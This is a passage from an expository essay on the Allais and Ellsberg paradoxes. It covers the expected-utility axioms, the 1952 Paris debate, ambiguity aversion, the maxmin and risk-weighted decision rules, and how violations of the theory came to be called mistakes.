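# The Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes: human error, or evidence against utility maximization as a model of intelligence?

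## What expected utility requires, and how the two paradoxes break it

The Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes are two sets of choice problems in which many people pick a combination of options that conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account in economics of rational choice under uncertainty. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the first in 1952, and the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg published the second in 1961. Under expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

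Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued ever since about whether the choosers are making a mistake or the theory is wrong. The answer matters to writers on AI because some of them expect very capable machines to maximize expected utility, even though people do not.

### Four axioms and a theorem

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 10 to winning $1,000 and 15 to winning $2,000. A coin flip for $2,000 then has an expected utility of 7.5, so the agent prefers $1,000 for certain, even though the average winnings are the same. The second $1,000 adds less utility than the first, which is enough to represent risk aversion within expected utility theory, so caution about gambles does not violate the theory.

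The utility numbers may look arbitrary. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947, in an appendix to the second edition of their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, that one can derive them from preferences. Their objects of choice are lotteries: lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Later authors restated the conditions on preference, and in the form that *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical defence of the theory, uses there are four:

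- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good, for that agent, as Y. No outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X mixed with some Z to the same chance of Y mixed with the same Z.

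Most of what follows depends on the independence axiom. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain its appeal with a coin that may be biased. If it lands tails, you get Z whatever you choose. If it lands heads, you get X or Y, whichever you chose beforehand. Your choice makes a difference only if the coin lands heads, so it seems that you should choose as you would if someone simply offered you X or Y. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, notes that the 1947 appendix had no such condition among its axioms, and that it emerged in the reworkings of the following years.

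The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if, for some utility function, the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

The proof needs independence to reduce every lottery to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a gamble between the best and worst that the agent finds exactly as good, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Each outcome in a lottery can then be swapped for its equivalent gamble, and independence ensures that the swaps leave the agent indifferent. After the last swap, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the overall chance of the best is the sum of each original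 outcome's probability times its utility. That sum is the expected utility, and the agent wants it as high as possible.

An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses *as if* it were maximizing expected utility. This result does not depend on how the agent makes its decisions, and the agent need not calculate anything or have any notion of utility. The axioms also let the agent want anything, and constrain only how its preferences relate to one another.

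### Savage's extension to unknown probabilities

Most choices in life, unlike bets on a roulette wheel, come without known probabilities. The American statistician Leonard Savage addressed this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his framework, people choose among acts, each of which fixes an outcome for every way the world might turn out. The theorist infers probabilities from bets instead of assuming them at the start. For example, a person who would rather win $10 if England bats first in a cricket match than win $10 if Australia does must think England is more likely to bat first. Savage proved that if someone's choices among acts satisfy a short set of postulates, that person chooses as if they assigned one definite probability to every event and maximized expected utility by those probabilities. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*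 (Zappia, 2021) describes the resulting theory as apparently covering every kind of uncertainty, not just lotteries.

Machina and Siniscalchi identify two of the postulates as the core of the system. The first requires that your choice of which event to bet on not depend on the size of the prize. The second, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two acts give the same result in some event, that result not affect your choice between them. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, gives a rationale for this principle. If you would not choose one act over another knowing that an event will happen, and would not choose it knowing that the event will not happen, then you should not choose it when you do not know whether the event will happen.

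The sure-thing principle resembles the independence axiom, with an uncertain event in place of the coin. The two are not mathematically equivalent, because the sure-thing principle concerns events and the independence axiom concerns stated probabilities. Mongin finds that decision theorists of the early 1950s often conflated them, including those at the 1952 Paris conference where Allais and Savage debated the theory. Allais did so too when he used an example with stated probabilities to challenge Savage's sure-thing principle.

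### Allais's two choices

Allais published the example in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953). It consists of two questions, with sums in French francs of the time, when 100 million francs were worth roughly $285,000.

| Option | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

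Many people choose A over B in the first question and D over C in the second, though how many depends on the stakes and the presentation. Option A makes you rich for certain, so B's 1% chance of leaving you with nothing seems a bad risk to take. In the second question you will probably win nothing either way, 10% and 11% look much alike, and D's prize is five times C's. Allais (1988), in *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science*, called the motive "the preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty".

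No expected-utility maximizer has these preferences. Write u(100) for the utility of winning 100 million francs, and likewise for the other two outcomes. Choosing A over B means:

u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100) + 0.01 × u(0)

Subtract 0.89 × u(100) from both sides:

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0)

Choosing D over C means:

0.10 × u(500) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(100) + 0.89 × u(0)

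Subtract 0.89 × u(0) from both sides:

0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(100)

The second and fourth lines contradict each other. The derivation uses no facts about the utilities, so it holds for every utility function, no matter how cautious or reckless the chooser is.

Risk aversion cannot explain a preference for both A over B and D over C. If u(0) is 0 and u(100) is 1, preferring A to B requires u(500) to be below 1.1, so the extra 400 million must add less than a tenth of the utility that the first 100 million did. That is strong risk aversion, and it is legitimate. But preferring D to C requires u(500) to be above 1.1. A very cautious maximizer therefore takes A and C, and a bolder one takes B and D. A maximizer could take A and D only if u(500) were exactly 1.1, and would then be indifferent between the options in each pair.

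Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) gives the same result without algebra. In 89% of cases, both options pay 100 million in the first question and nothing in the second. In the remaining 11%, both questions offer the same choice between a certain 100 million and a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. People who take A and D therefore choose differently between the same two options.

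Stated like this, the choices conflict with independence in particular. Mongin makes the step explicit by treating the remaining 11% as a lottery, L, which pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Option B is then an 11% chance of playing L and an 89% chance of 100 million, while option D is an 11% chance of playing L and an 89% chance of nothing. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B prefers 100 million to L, and anyone who prefers D to C prefers L to 100 million. The argument also assumes that a person treats an 11% chance of playing L as equivalent to the plain list of prizes and probabilities in the table. Someone who rejected this assumption could satisfy independence and still choose A and D.

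The lottery L also yields a simpler version of the problem, which theorists call the common-ratio form. Ask first for a choice between 100 million for certain and L. Then multiply both chances of winning by 0.11. The certain prize becomes an 11% chance of 100 million, and the 10/11 chance of 500 million becomes a 10% chance: options C and D again. With u(0) set at 0, the two comparisons are:

u(100) against 10/11 × u(500)

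0.11 × u(100) against 0.10 × u(500)

The lower line is the upper one multiplied by 0.11, and multiplying both sides by the same positive number cannot change which is larger. An expected-utility maximizer who takes the certain 100 million must therefore also take the 11% chance of it. People show the Allais pattern when they take the 100 million while it is certain but switch to the larger prize once both chances have shrunk by the same factor, a change that independence makes irrelevant. These choices include no 89% chance of a shared prize that could distract people, and the only change is that the 100 million is no longer certain.

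Both derivations assume that "nothing" is the same outcome wherever it occurs, which one might doubt. Someone who takes B and wins nothing knows they gave up a certain fortune, while someone who takes D and wins nothing would most likely have won nothing with C as well. If the regret counts as part of the outcome, "nothing, when I could have had 100 million" may have a much lower utility than plain "nothing", and the contradiction disappears. The problem with this defence is that any set of choices would fit the theory if there were no limit on how finely outcomes could be divided. *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Whether A and D conflict with expected utility then depends on a question that algebra can't settle: whether a rational person may care about this kind of regret.

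### Ellsberg's urn

In Ellsberg's problem, unlike Allais's, you don't know all the probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you choose first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
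| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg reports that people most often choose bets I and IV. He collected these answers informally, by putting hypothetical bets to colleagues and seminar audiences, but Machina and Siniscalchi report that experiments have since confirmed the pattern. Bets I and IV attract people because their odds are known. Bet I has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, while the chance for bet II could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Bet IV has exactly a 2/3 chance, while the chance for bet III could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

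Since every bet pays either $100 or nothing, an expected-utility maximizer who likes money simply takes the bet that is likelier to win, and the shape of the utility function drops out altogether. Let p be the probability that the chooser gives to black. Yellow then has a probability of 2/3 − p. Preferring I to II means:

1/3 > p

Preferring IV to III means:

2/3 > 1/3 + (2/3 − p), and so p > 1/3

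The probability of drawing black cannot be both below and above 1/3. Suspicion of the experimenter does not justify both usual choices either, so long as it amounts to a single set of probabilities. If you think that someone has kept the black balls out of the urn, bet I is better than bet II. But then every ball that isn't red must be yellow, so bet III, which wins on red or yellow, is better than bet IV. To justify both choices, you would have to believe that black is scarce when you consider the first pair of bets and plentiful when you consider the second.

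The choices break the sure-thing principle. Within each pair, the two bets pay the same on yellow, nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second. Without the yellow column, bet III is identical to bet I, and bet IV to bet II. Ellsberg noted that a smaller group chose II and III, the bets with unknown odds, and these people violate the principle just as much.

A variant with two urns has the same structure. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. People tend to be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, but for either colour they prefer to draw from the urn with the known mix. If these choices reflected their probabilities, they would be giving both red and black a probability below one half in the unknown urn, even though the two must add up to one. Ellsberg reported that the preference weakened a little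 but persisted when people had first drawn one red and one black ball from the unknown urn as a sample, so it does not depend on total ignorance of the mix.

Ellsberg attributed these choices to ambiguity, which depends on how much information one has about the odds, what kind it is, and how reliable it is. Theorists now call the dislike of bets with unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. It departs more radically from Savage's theory than Allais's example does, because someone who chooses I and IV has no single set of probabilities to combine with utilities. Someone who chooses A and D may have exact probabilities for every event and only combine them with utilities in a way that expected utility forbids.

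### Three claims about expected utility

"Expected utility theory" can refer to at least three claims: that people maximize expected utility, that they should, and that sufficiently capable agents will, whatever people do. Decision theorists call the first claim descriptive and the second normative. Zappia traces this distinction in the field to the economist Jacob Marschak, who stressed it in 1950. *Review of Maurice Allais, Critique des Postulats et Axiomes de l'École Américaine* (1959) gives Allais's central thesis as the normative claim that a rational man need not maximize expected utility, but economists later came to treat his example mainly as evidence about behaviour. Ellsberg disputed both the descriptive and the normative claim, writing of reasonable people who "neither wish nor tend to conform" to Savage's postulates.

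The experiments directly contradict the claim that people maximize expected utility. Anyone who strictly prefers A to B and D to C is not maximizing the expected utility of money in those choices, and anyone who strictly prefers I to II and IV to III is not maximizing it under any single set of probabilities. A careless slip can also produce a violation, so one person's answers need careful interpretation. But if people slip equally often on both of Allais's questions, slips should produce B with C about as often as A with D, so a clear surplus of A with D needs some other explanation. The experiments don't rule out the looser claim that people come close to maximizing in most of their ordinary decisions, which depends on how often they depart from the theory and by how much.

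People's choices alone cannot refute the claim that they *should* maximize expected utility, just as their mistakes in long division don't show that arithmetic is wrong. Drawing conclusions about what people ought to choose from what they do choose requires a further premise, and Savage's side of the debate supplied one. According to Ellsberg, they expected people to follow the axioms because people would want to, at least after reflection. By that standard, a violation is evidence for the axioms if the person regrets it on seeing the conflict, and evidence against them if the person calmly repeats it. Testing the normative claim therefore requires recording what people do after someone has explained the problem to them, not just counting their first answers.

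The claim about sufficiently capable agents is a prediction, and it is logically independent of the other two. One can hold that people are wrong to violate the axioms and that a more capable machine will not, or that the axioms are the right ideal but no agent with finite time and computing power will ever satisfy them. One can even consistently hold that violations are reasonable but will disappear anyway, if agents that commit them lose out to agents that do not. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem cannot settle which position is right, because it assumes an agent that already satisfies the axioms. Experiments on human subjects cannot settle it either, unless people are a fair sample of capable agents. Support for the prediction has to come from the behaviour of increasingly capable systems, or from an argument that some pressure removes violations as capability grows. The usual candidate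 for that pressure is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but together leave it worse off for certain.

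## The case that reasonable people may violate the axioms

From 12 to 17 May 1952, the French research agency CNRS hosted a conference in Paris on the theory of risk. Savage, Marschak and the economist Paul Samuelson defended expected utility, which Samuelson had opposed until shortly before. Their main opponents were three Frenchmen, Allais, Massé and Morlat, all trained as engineers.

The two sides hardly argued about how people behave. Mongin, who studied the proceedings in detail, found that almost every participant already accepted that people do not maximize expected utility. Marschak said early on that the theory was "too rigid" to describe behaviour. Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" as an explanation of what real people do, and defended it only as a norm. Savage presented his postulates as principles that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene". Only Milton Friedman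 tried persistently to turn the discussion towards behaviour, and he got a terse response. This suited Allais, who wanted to know whether a rational man should follow expected utility and told the meeting, "The problem lies here and nowhere else."

Allais's famous example did not come up in the sessions. According to the usual account, he tried it on Savage in an informal conversation at the conference, and Savage gave answers that violated his own postulates, though he later retracted those answers. Allais wrote the example up that summer. Mongin suspects that Allais turned to examples because a week of abstract argument had persuaded nobody.

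Morlat did put a similar example to the meeting, and it deserves to be better known:

| Option | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1% | 49% | 50% | 0 |
| F | 2% | 48% | 0 | 50% |
| G | 49% | 1% | 50% | 0 |
| H | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Morlat reported that many men "thought to be reasonable" prefer E to F but H to G, and he saw nothing unreasonable in it. Moving from E to F, or from G to H, adds one percentage point to the risk of death and turns an even chance of 2,000 francs into an even chance of a million. The pairs differ only in a 48% chance that both options share, which brings 1,000 francs in the first pair and the guillotine in the second, so switching preference between them violates independence. Yet doubling a 1% risk of death feels quite different from raising a 49% risk to 50%. None of the four options is certain, so a taste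 for certainty in the strict sense can't fully explain such choices.

### Allais's rational man

Mongin thinks later readers overlooked a structured argument in Allais's 1953 article. Allais starts from what the conference had already agreed, that expected utility does not describe the "real man", which leaves only the "rational man" in dispute. He argues that deriving the theory from axioms does not settle this dispute, because one can still ask whether a rational man has to obey any given axiom.

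Allais then defines a rational person as one who ranks options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and respects what theorists now call stochastic dominance. This last condition means that he prefers one option to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of winnings and a better chance of reaching some level. In Allais's first question, option A gives the better chance of winning at least 100 million and option B gives the better chance of winning 500 million, so neither dominates the other. The same holds for C and D in the second question. A person can therefore choose A and D without violating the definition.

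A defender of expected utility could answer that Allais had merely picked weaker axioms to suit his conclusion. Mongin conjectures that Allais foresaw this reply and added a further step to meet it. The step was to define rationality by observing the choices of people whom everyone accepts as rational, rather than in the abstract. Allais called this the "experimental definition of rationality" and used the paradox to illustrate it. He held that very prudent people who understand probability perfectly well will choose A and D, and will stand by those choices after full reflection and when an opponent challenges them.

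People who violate the axioms can give reasons, the most obvious being the security of a guaranteed fortune. Allais also argued that chances can complement one another, much as goods do. An 11% chance of 100 million has a different value when the other 89% brings the same sum, making the fortune certain, than when the other 89% brings nothing. Mongin doubts that many people reason this way as they choose, though a reflective person might do so afterwards. Unlike the appeal to security, this argument covers cases like Morlat's, in which no option is certain. Allais leaves it out of several later texts, which Mongin regards as a weakness in Allais's case.

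The argument could support the weaker conclusion that a rational person may depart from expected utility, or the stronger one that rationality sometimes requires it. Allais was drawn to the stronger conclusion. *A Million for Sure*, a popular account of the paradox, treats the preference for security as irrational, but it also quotes Allais's opposite charge that implications of the axiom "may turn out to be quite irrational in certain psychological situations".

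Mongin thinks that Allais's reasons establish only the weaker conclusion, that a person could sensibly choose A and D, and not that someone who chooses A and C has made a mistake. Economists usually understand rationality as consistency, which doesn't determine how much weight to give to certainty or how fast the value of extra money should fall. The weaker conclusion still mattered in Paris, because it contradicted Samuelson's claim that the axioms follow from the very notion of rationality under risk.

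To see how Allais might have reached the stronger conclusion, Mongin looks at how Allais described the people making the choices. Allais repeatedly called them prudent, well versed in probability, and rational "by general consent". Mongin takes the underlying idea to be that a rational man tries to bring each choice under general rules of conduct that he is prepared to answer for. If such a man has a rule about protecting a secure fortune, and that rule permits only A and D, then he would violate his own principles by maximizing expected utility. This condition is demanding, since many rules that allow A and D also allow choices that fit expected utility, and Mongin doubts that Allais worked all of this out.

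The argument also requires a way to identify rational people. For his poll later in 1952, Allais relied largely on decision theorists and students at an elite engineering school, but Mongin agrees with critics that professional reputation and exam results are poor evidence of rationality. The argument could also be circular, because if Allais counts people as rational partly because their choices seem sensible to him, he cannot use those choices to show what rationality permits. Mongin proposes using an experiment to identify people whose final choices agree with the rules they endorse, as some experimenters came close to doing in the 1970s.

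On this reading, the paradox began as an objection to expected utility theory as a norm and only later became a refutation of it as a description of behaviour. Mongin dates the change to 1979, when the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used variants of Allais's problem purely as evidence about behaviour. He also rejects the claim that the theory's defenders retreated to calling it a norm only after Allais had refuted it as a description. The conference record supports him on this, although Savage and Friedman had defended the theory as an empirical description as recently as 1948.

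Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, gives a different history. Drawing on letters between Allais and Savage, he concludes that the two men never found common ground because Allais treated every axiom as an empirical claim that observation could refute directly, while Savage saw the axioms as general characterizations that a few contrary cases would not overturn. Mongin objects that this makes Allais's view of the axioms descriptive. The proceedings favour Mongin, since Allais said explicitly that the behaviour of real men was not at issue. But the two histories differ less than they seem to, because if the considered choices of rational people help to define rationality, then observing those people can refute an axiom even when the axiom is a norm.

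### Ellsberg's deliberate violators

Ellsberg accepted Savage's test for the axioms, which was whether people, on reflection, want to follow them. He therefore looked for people who understood the axioms, saw that their choices violated them, and still wanted to keep those choices.

Ellsberg's colleagues varied in their reactions. Samuelson and the economist Gérard Debreu did not violate the axioms, or said that they would not. Marschak and Norman Dalkey, of the RAND Corporation, violated them "cheerfully, even with gusto". The statistician Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them but felt guilty about it, and he later argued that people like him needed better training. Others, including some who had previously felt committed to the axioms, persisted in violating them with some sadness.

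Savage was one of those who persisted in violating the axioms. Zappia finds no denial of this in Savage's publications or surviving letters, even in his private exchanges with de Finetti, his closest ally. Savage's silence about Ellsberg's urns is striking because he had attributed his first answers to Allais to error.

Ellsberg does not say how many people gave each response, so his evidence cannot show how common it is to violate the postulates deliberately. But a few clear cases are enough to contradict the claim that nobody would want to violate them.

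He also explains why someone might want to violate the axioms. Suppose you must choose between two actions and know little about the odds. Your best guess, based on everything you know, slightly favors action II over action I. But several other sets of probabilities look nearly as reasonable, and action II does terribly on some of them, while action I does acceptably on all of them. You may then prefer action I.

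Ellsberg imagines an exasperated defender of Savage objecting that this way of choosing counts the bad possibilities twice. The defender says that the chooser's best guess already gives them their proper weight, so he should just act on it. The chooser replies that a best guess based on very little is a weak reason to act. He would bet pennies on it, but when the stakes are high he also wants to know how much he could reasonably expect to lose. Choosing this way leads him to actions whose value does not depend heavily on which of the reasonable guesses is right, and he gives up little if his best guess is right.

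The disagreement is about whether confidence in a probability is a separate input to a decision. Savage's theory leaves it out, so two events with a probability of one half are interchangeable as bets, even if one estimate is based on a thousand observations and the other on none. Ellsberg argues that adjusting the probabilities does not fully account for weak evidence. Any evidence about which colour is likelier should already have changed the probabilities, and one can still ask how far to trust them.

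Ellsberg thought that the axioms suited someone willing to act on one definite set of probabilities. He expected trouble where information is scarce or experts conflict, such as in predicting the results of research and development or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. He admitted that a cautious rule tends to favour familiar actions over new ones, perhaps even when the familiar ones carry high risks. He claimed only that his reasons were no weaker than the arguments on the other side.

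### A rule for unknown odds

People who violate the axioms need not be choosing haphazardly. Ellsberg proposed a formula that produces the usual answers to his urn problem. For each bet, take its expected utility on your best guess and also its lowest expected utility on any set of probabilities you consider reasonable. Then average the two, giving the best guess a weight ρ that reflects your confidence in it:

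index = ρ × best-guess value + (1 − ρ) × lowest value

In the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, suppose that winning $100 has a utility of 6 and winning nothing has a utility of 0. Your best guess is that the three colours are equally likely, but any mix of black and yellow seems possible, and your confidence in that guess, ρ, is only 1/4.

| Bet | Wins on | Best-guess value | Lowest value | Index |
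|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| II | Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| III | Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The chooser therefore prefers bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III, which is the Ellsberg pattern. With more evidence about the urn, ρ might rise to 3/4. The indices of bets II and III would then rise to 1.5 and 3.5, and the preference for known odds would weaken but not disappear. The chooser maximizes expected utility only when ρ reaches 1. The rule also allows for trade-offs. Ellsberg reports that many people still choose the urn with the known mix when it holds 49 winning balls out of 100 instead of 50, but switch if its odds get bad enough.

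Savage wanted more than a formula. Zappia's reading of his letters is that he would have given serious thought to a revised theory if his critics had supplied a full set of axioms for one, which they could not do at the time. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied one in 1989, 18 years after Savage's death, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. Their chooser has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one. The value of an act is its lowest expected utility over that set, and the chooser takes the act whose lowest value is highest:

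value of an act = the minimum, over all p in C, of its expected utility under p

We can apply the rule to the urn by assigning a utility of 1 to winning $100 and 0 to winning nothing. The probability of black, b, can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 − b.

- Bet I is worth 1/3 whatever b is.
- Bet II is worth b, which is 0 at its lowest, when there are no black balls.
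- Bet III is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which is 1/3 at its lowest, when there are no yellow balls.
- Bet IV is worth 2/3 whatever b is.

Under the maxmin rule, the chooser judges each bet by its chance of winning with the mix of balls that is worst for that bet. A chooser who wants an acceptable chance of winning whatever the mix therefore prefers bet I to bet II, by 1/3 to 0, and bet IV to bet III, by 2/3 to 1/3. No single value of b has to justify both choices, because the worst mix can differ between bets.

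Using the widest possible set of probabilities makes a maxmin chooser extremely cautious. In the two-urn problem, such a chooser would prefer an urn with a single winning ball in 100 to the urn with an unknown mix, because the unknown urn might contain no winning balls. But the set can be narrower. Someone who is confident that the 90-ball urn holds between 20 and 40 black balls values bet II at 20/90 and bet III at 50/90. That person still prefers bet I, at 30/90, to bet II and bet IV, at 60/90, to bet III, but by a much smaller margin. Ellsberg's formula is a case of the maxmin rule with a narrower set. At ρ = 1/4, it gives the same values as a set in which the probability of black runs from 1/12 to 7/12.

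Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms also show which part of independence must be given up. Suppose you are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the urn with the unknown mix. If a fair coin toss picks your colour instead, you have exactly an even chance of winning, whatever the mix. Independence requires you to be indifferent between the coin toss and either of the original bets. Gilboa and Schmeidler let you prefer the coin toss, because mixing the two bets cancels out the uncertainty about the urn. They keep independence when bets are mixed with a constant outcome, because that cannot cancel the uncertainty.

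The three-colour urn works in a similar way. Adding yellow to a bet on black removes the ambiguity, and adding yellow to a bet on red creates it. Under the sure-thing principle, you should ignore yellow, but adding it changes what you know about your chances of winning.

### A rule for known odds

Neither of these rules can produce Allais's choices, because when the chooser knows the probabilities, the set shrinks to a single distribution and the chooser maximizes expected utility. Ellsberg came to see this as a problem. He studied Allais's work only after writing his 1961 paper. In his doctoral thesis the next year, he began to doubt the axioms even for known probabilities, but he never found a rule that covered both known and unknown ones.

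In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may follow a different rule for choices with known odds. The rule takes its form from the rank-dependent models that economists had developed since the early 1980s to describe behaviour. It adds a risk function, r, to the usual utilities and probabilities. The function turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1 and never falls as the probability rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1.

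To find an option's risk-weighted expected utility, list its outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Start with the utility of the worst, since you will get at least that much. Then, for each step up the list, add the extra utility, multiplied by the weight of your chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here P₂ is the chance of getting x₂ or better, and so on up to Pₙ. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², any probability between 0 and 1 gets a weight smaller than the probability itself, and Buchak calls a person who weighs chances this way risk-avoidant.

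Take r(p) = p², and let winning nothing, 100 million and 500 million francs have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Allais's four options then come out as follows:

| Option | Calculation | REU | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

A beats B and D beats C, as in the Allais pattern, while an expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would choose B and D. With this risk function, any utility for 500 million between 1.21 and 2.99 produces the Allais pattern.

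The rule quantifies Allais's "security in the neighbourhood of certainty". Raising the chance of winning from 99% to 100% adds 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199 to the weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021. The extra percentage point therefore adds more than nine times as much weight next to certainty. The rule does not allow every violation, because a risk-avoidant person, whose weights rise ever more steeply, may take A and D but can never take B and C.

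The squaring function used in the example does not explain the common-ratio form of the paradox, in which the two winning chances shrink by the same factor. The square of 0.10 divided by the square of 0.11 equals the square of 10/11, so the chooser's preference stays the same when the chances shrink. Other risk functions can explain it. With r(p) = p/(2 − p) and a utility of 1.15 for 500 million, the chooser takes the certain 100 million over a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million (1 against 0.958), but takes D over C (0.0605 against 0.0582). The chooser also takes A over B.

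As long as r always rises, a chooser who follows the rule never takes an option that another one dominates. He also ranks every pair of options consistently and uses the stated probabilities, so he meets every condition in Allais's abstract definition. But because he has a single probability for each event, he cannot show the Ellsberg pattern.

### Whether the spread of chances can matter in itself

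On Buchak's view, a risk-avoidant person knows that a 10% chance is a 10% chance, so the weights are not distorted beliefs. She thinks that choosing well as a means to your ends requires settling three things: how much you want each outcome, how likely each action is to bring it about, and how to trade a better worst case against a better best case. Expected utility theory settles the third for everyone by counting only the average utility. She argues that means-end reasoning does not require that answer, and that a rational person can also care, for its own sake, about how an option spreads its chances over outcomes.

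Suppose you want a bicycle and a painting, and owning one doesn't change how much you want the other. One gamble gives you the bicycle if a coin lands heads and the painting if it lands tails. Another gives you both on heads and nothing on tails. If each prize adds a utility of 1, both gambles have an expected utility of 1, and the theory requires you to be indifferent. Many people would still choose the first gamble to be sure of getting something. The falling value of extra goods can't justify this preference, because the second prize adds as much utility as the first. A person with r(p) = p² values the first gamble at 1 and the second at 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

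The main objection is that only one outcome of a gamble happens. Butter can make bread better because you eat them together, but a coin toss never gives you both heads and tails. Samuelson argued along these lines in Paris, reasoning much as in the example of the biased coin that a result two lotteries share cannot favour either of them. The outcomes that don't happen should therefore not affect how you value the one that does.

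Allais replied that Samuelson was judging the lotteries as if part of the uncertainty had already been resolved, whereas someone choosing beforehand faces the whole combination of chances. Mongin adds that Samuelson's argument works only if the prizes are assigned to chance events in a convenient way. For example, if there are 100 numbered tickets, and C pays on tickets 1 to 11 and D on tickets 91 to 100, the probabilities are exactly Allais's, but C and D share a result only on tickets 12 to 90. What remains after removing those tickets no longer matches the choice between A and B. This objection has limited force against someone who thinks, as Allais seems to have, that only the prizes and their probabilities matter, because such a person has no reason to care which tickets pay.

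Buchak's reply develops the one that Allais made. She can grant that 100 million francs is worth the same to you once you have it, whatever else might have happened. But the prospect of it contributes differently to the value of each gamble, because it is the guaranteed minimum in A and the best possible outcome in C. You choose a gamble before you know its outcome, so you are choosing the whole spread of outcomes. Her axioms therefore keep a restricted form of the sure-thing principle, which lets you ignore a shared result as long as changing it does not alter how the circumstances rank from worst to best for you. In Allais's problem, changing the shared 89% from 100 million to nothing moves it from the middle of B's outcomes to the bottom, so the restricted principle does not apply.

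A defender of expected utility can count regret or disappointment as part of the outcome. Buchak answers that a person may feel neither emotion afterwards and still care, before choosing, how good the worst case is. Treating this concern as a feeling attached to some outcome misdescribes the person's reasons.

The objection is also weaker than it seems, because nobody ever receives an expected utility either. It is a feature of the whole gamble, just as the worst case and the spread are. The usual argument for giving it special status is that averages decide how you do over many gambles. This argument is strong for repeated small bets. The total of a long series of independent bets almost certainly falls close to its average, so a risk-avoidant person who evaluates the series as a whole will value it much as an expected-utility maximizer does. But Allais's choice is a single gamble for a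 fortune, where the long-run argument is weakest and Buchak's defence is strongest. Even if her defence succeeds, it supports only the weaker of the conclusions that Mongin found in Allais, because her account also counts expected-utility maximizers, for whom r(p) = p, as rational.

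## How violations came to be called mistakes, from Savage to Kahneman and Tversky

The error reading, the view that violating expected utility is a mistake, began with Savage's account of his own answers. In *The Foundations of Statistics* he recalls that when Allais put the two questions to him, he immediately chose A over B and D over C, and he admits he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to both choices. He saw from the algebra that they conflicted with his theory. He thought someone in this position must reflect on the case and decide whether to keep the first impression or accept what the theory implies.

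To do so, Savage imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which wins. He restated the prizes in dollars:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

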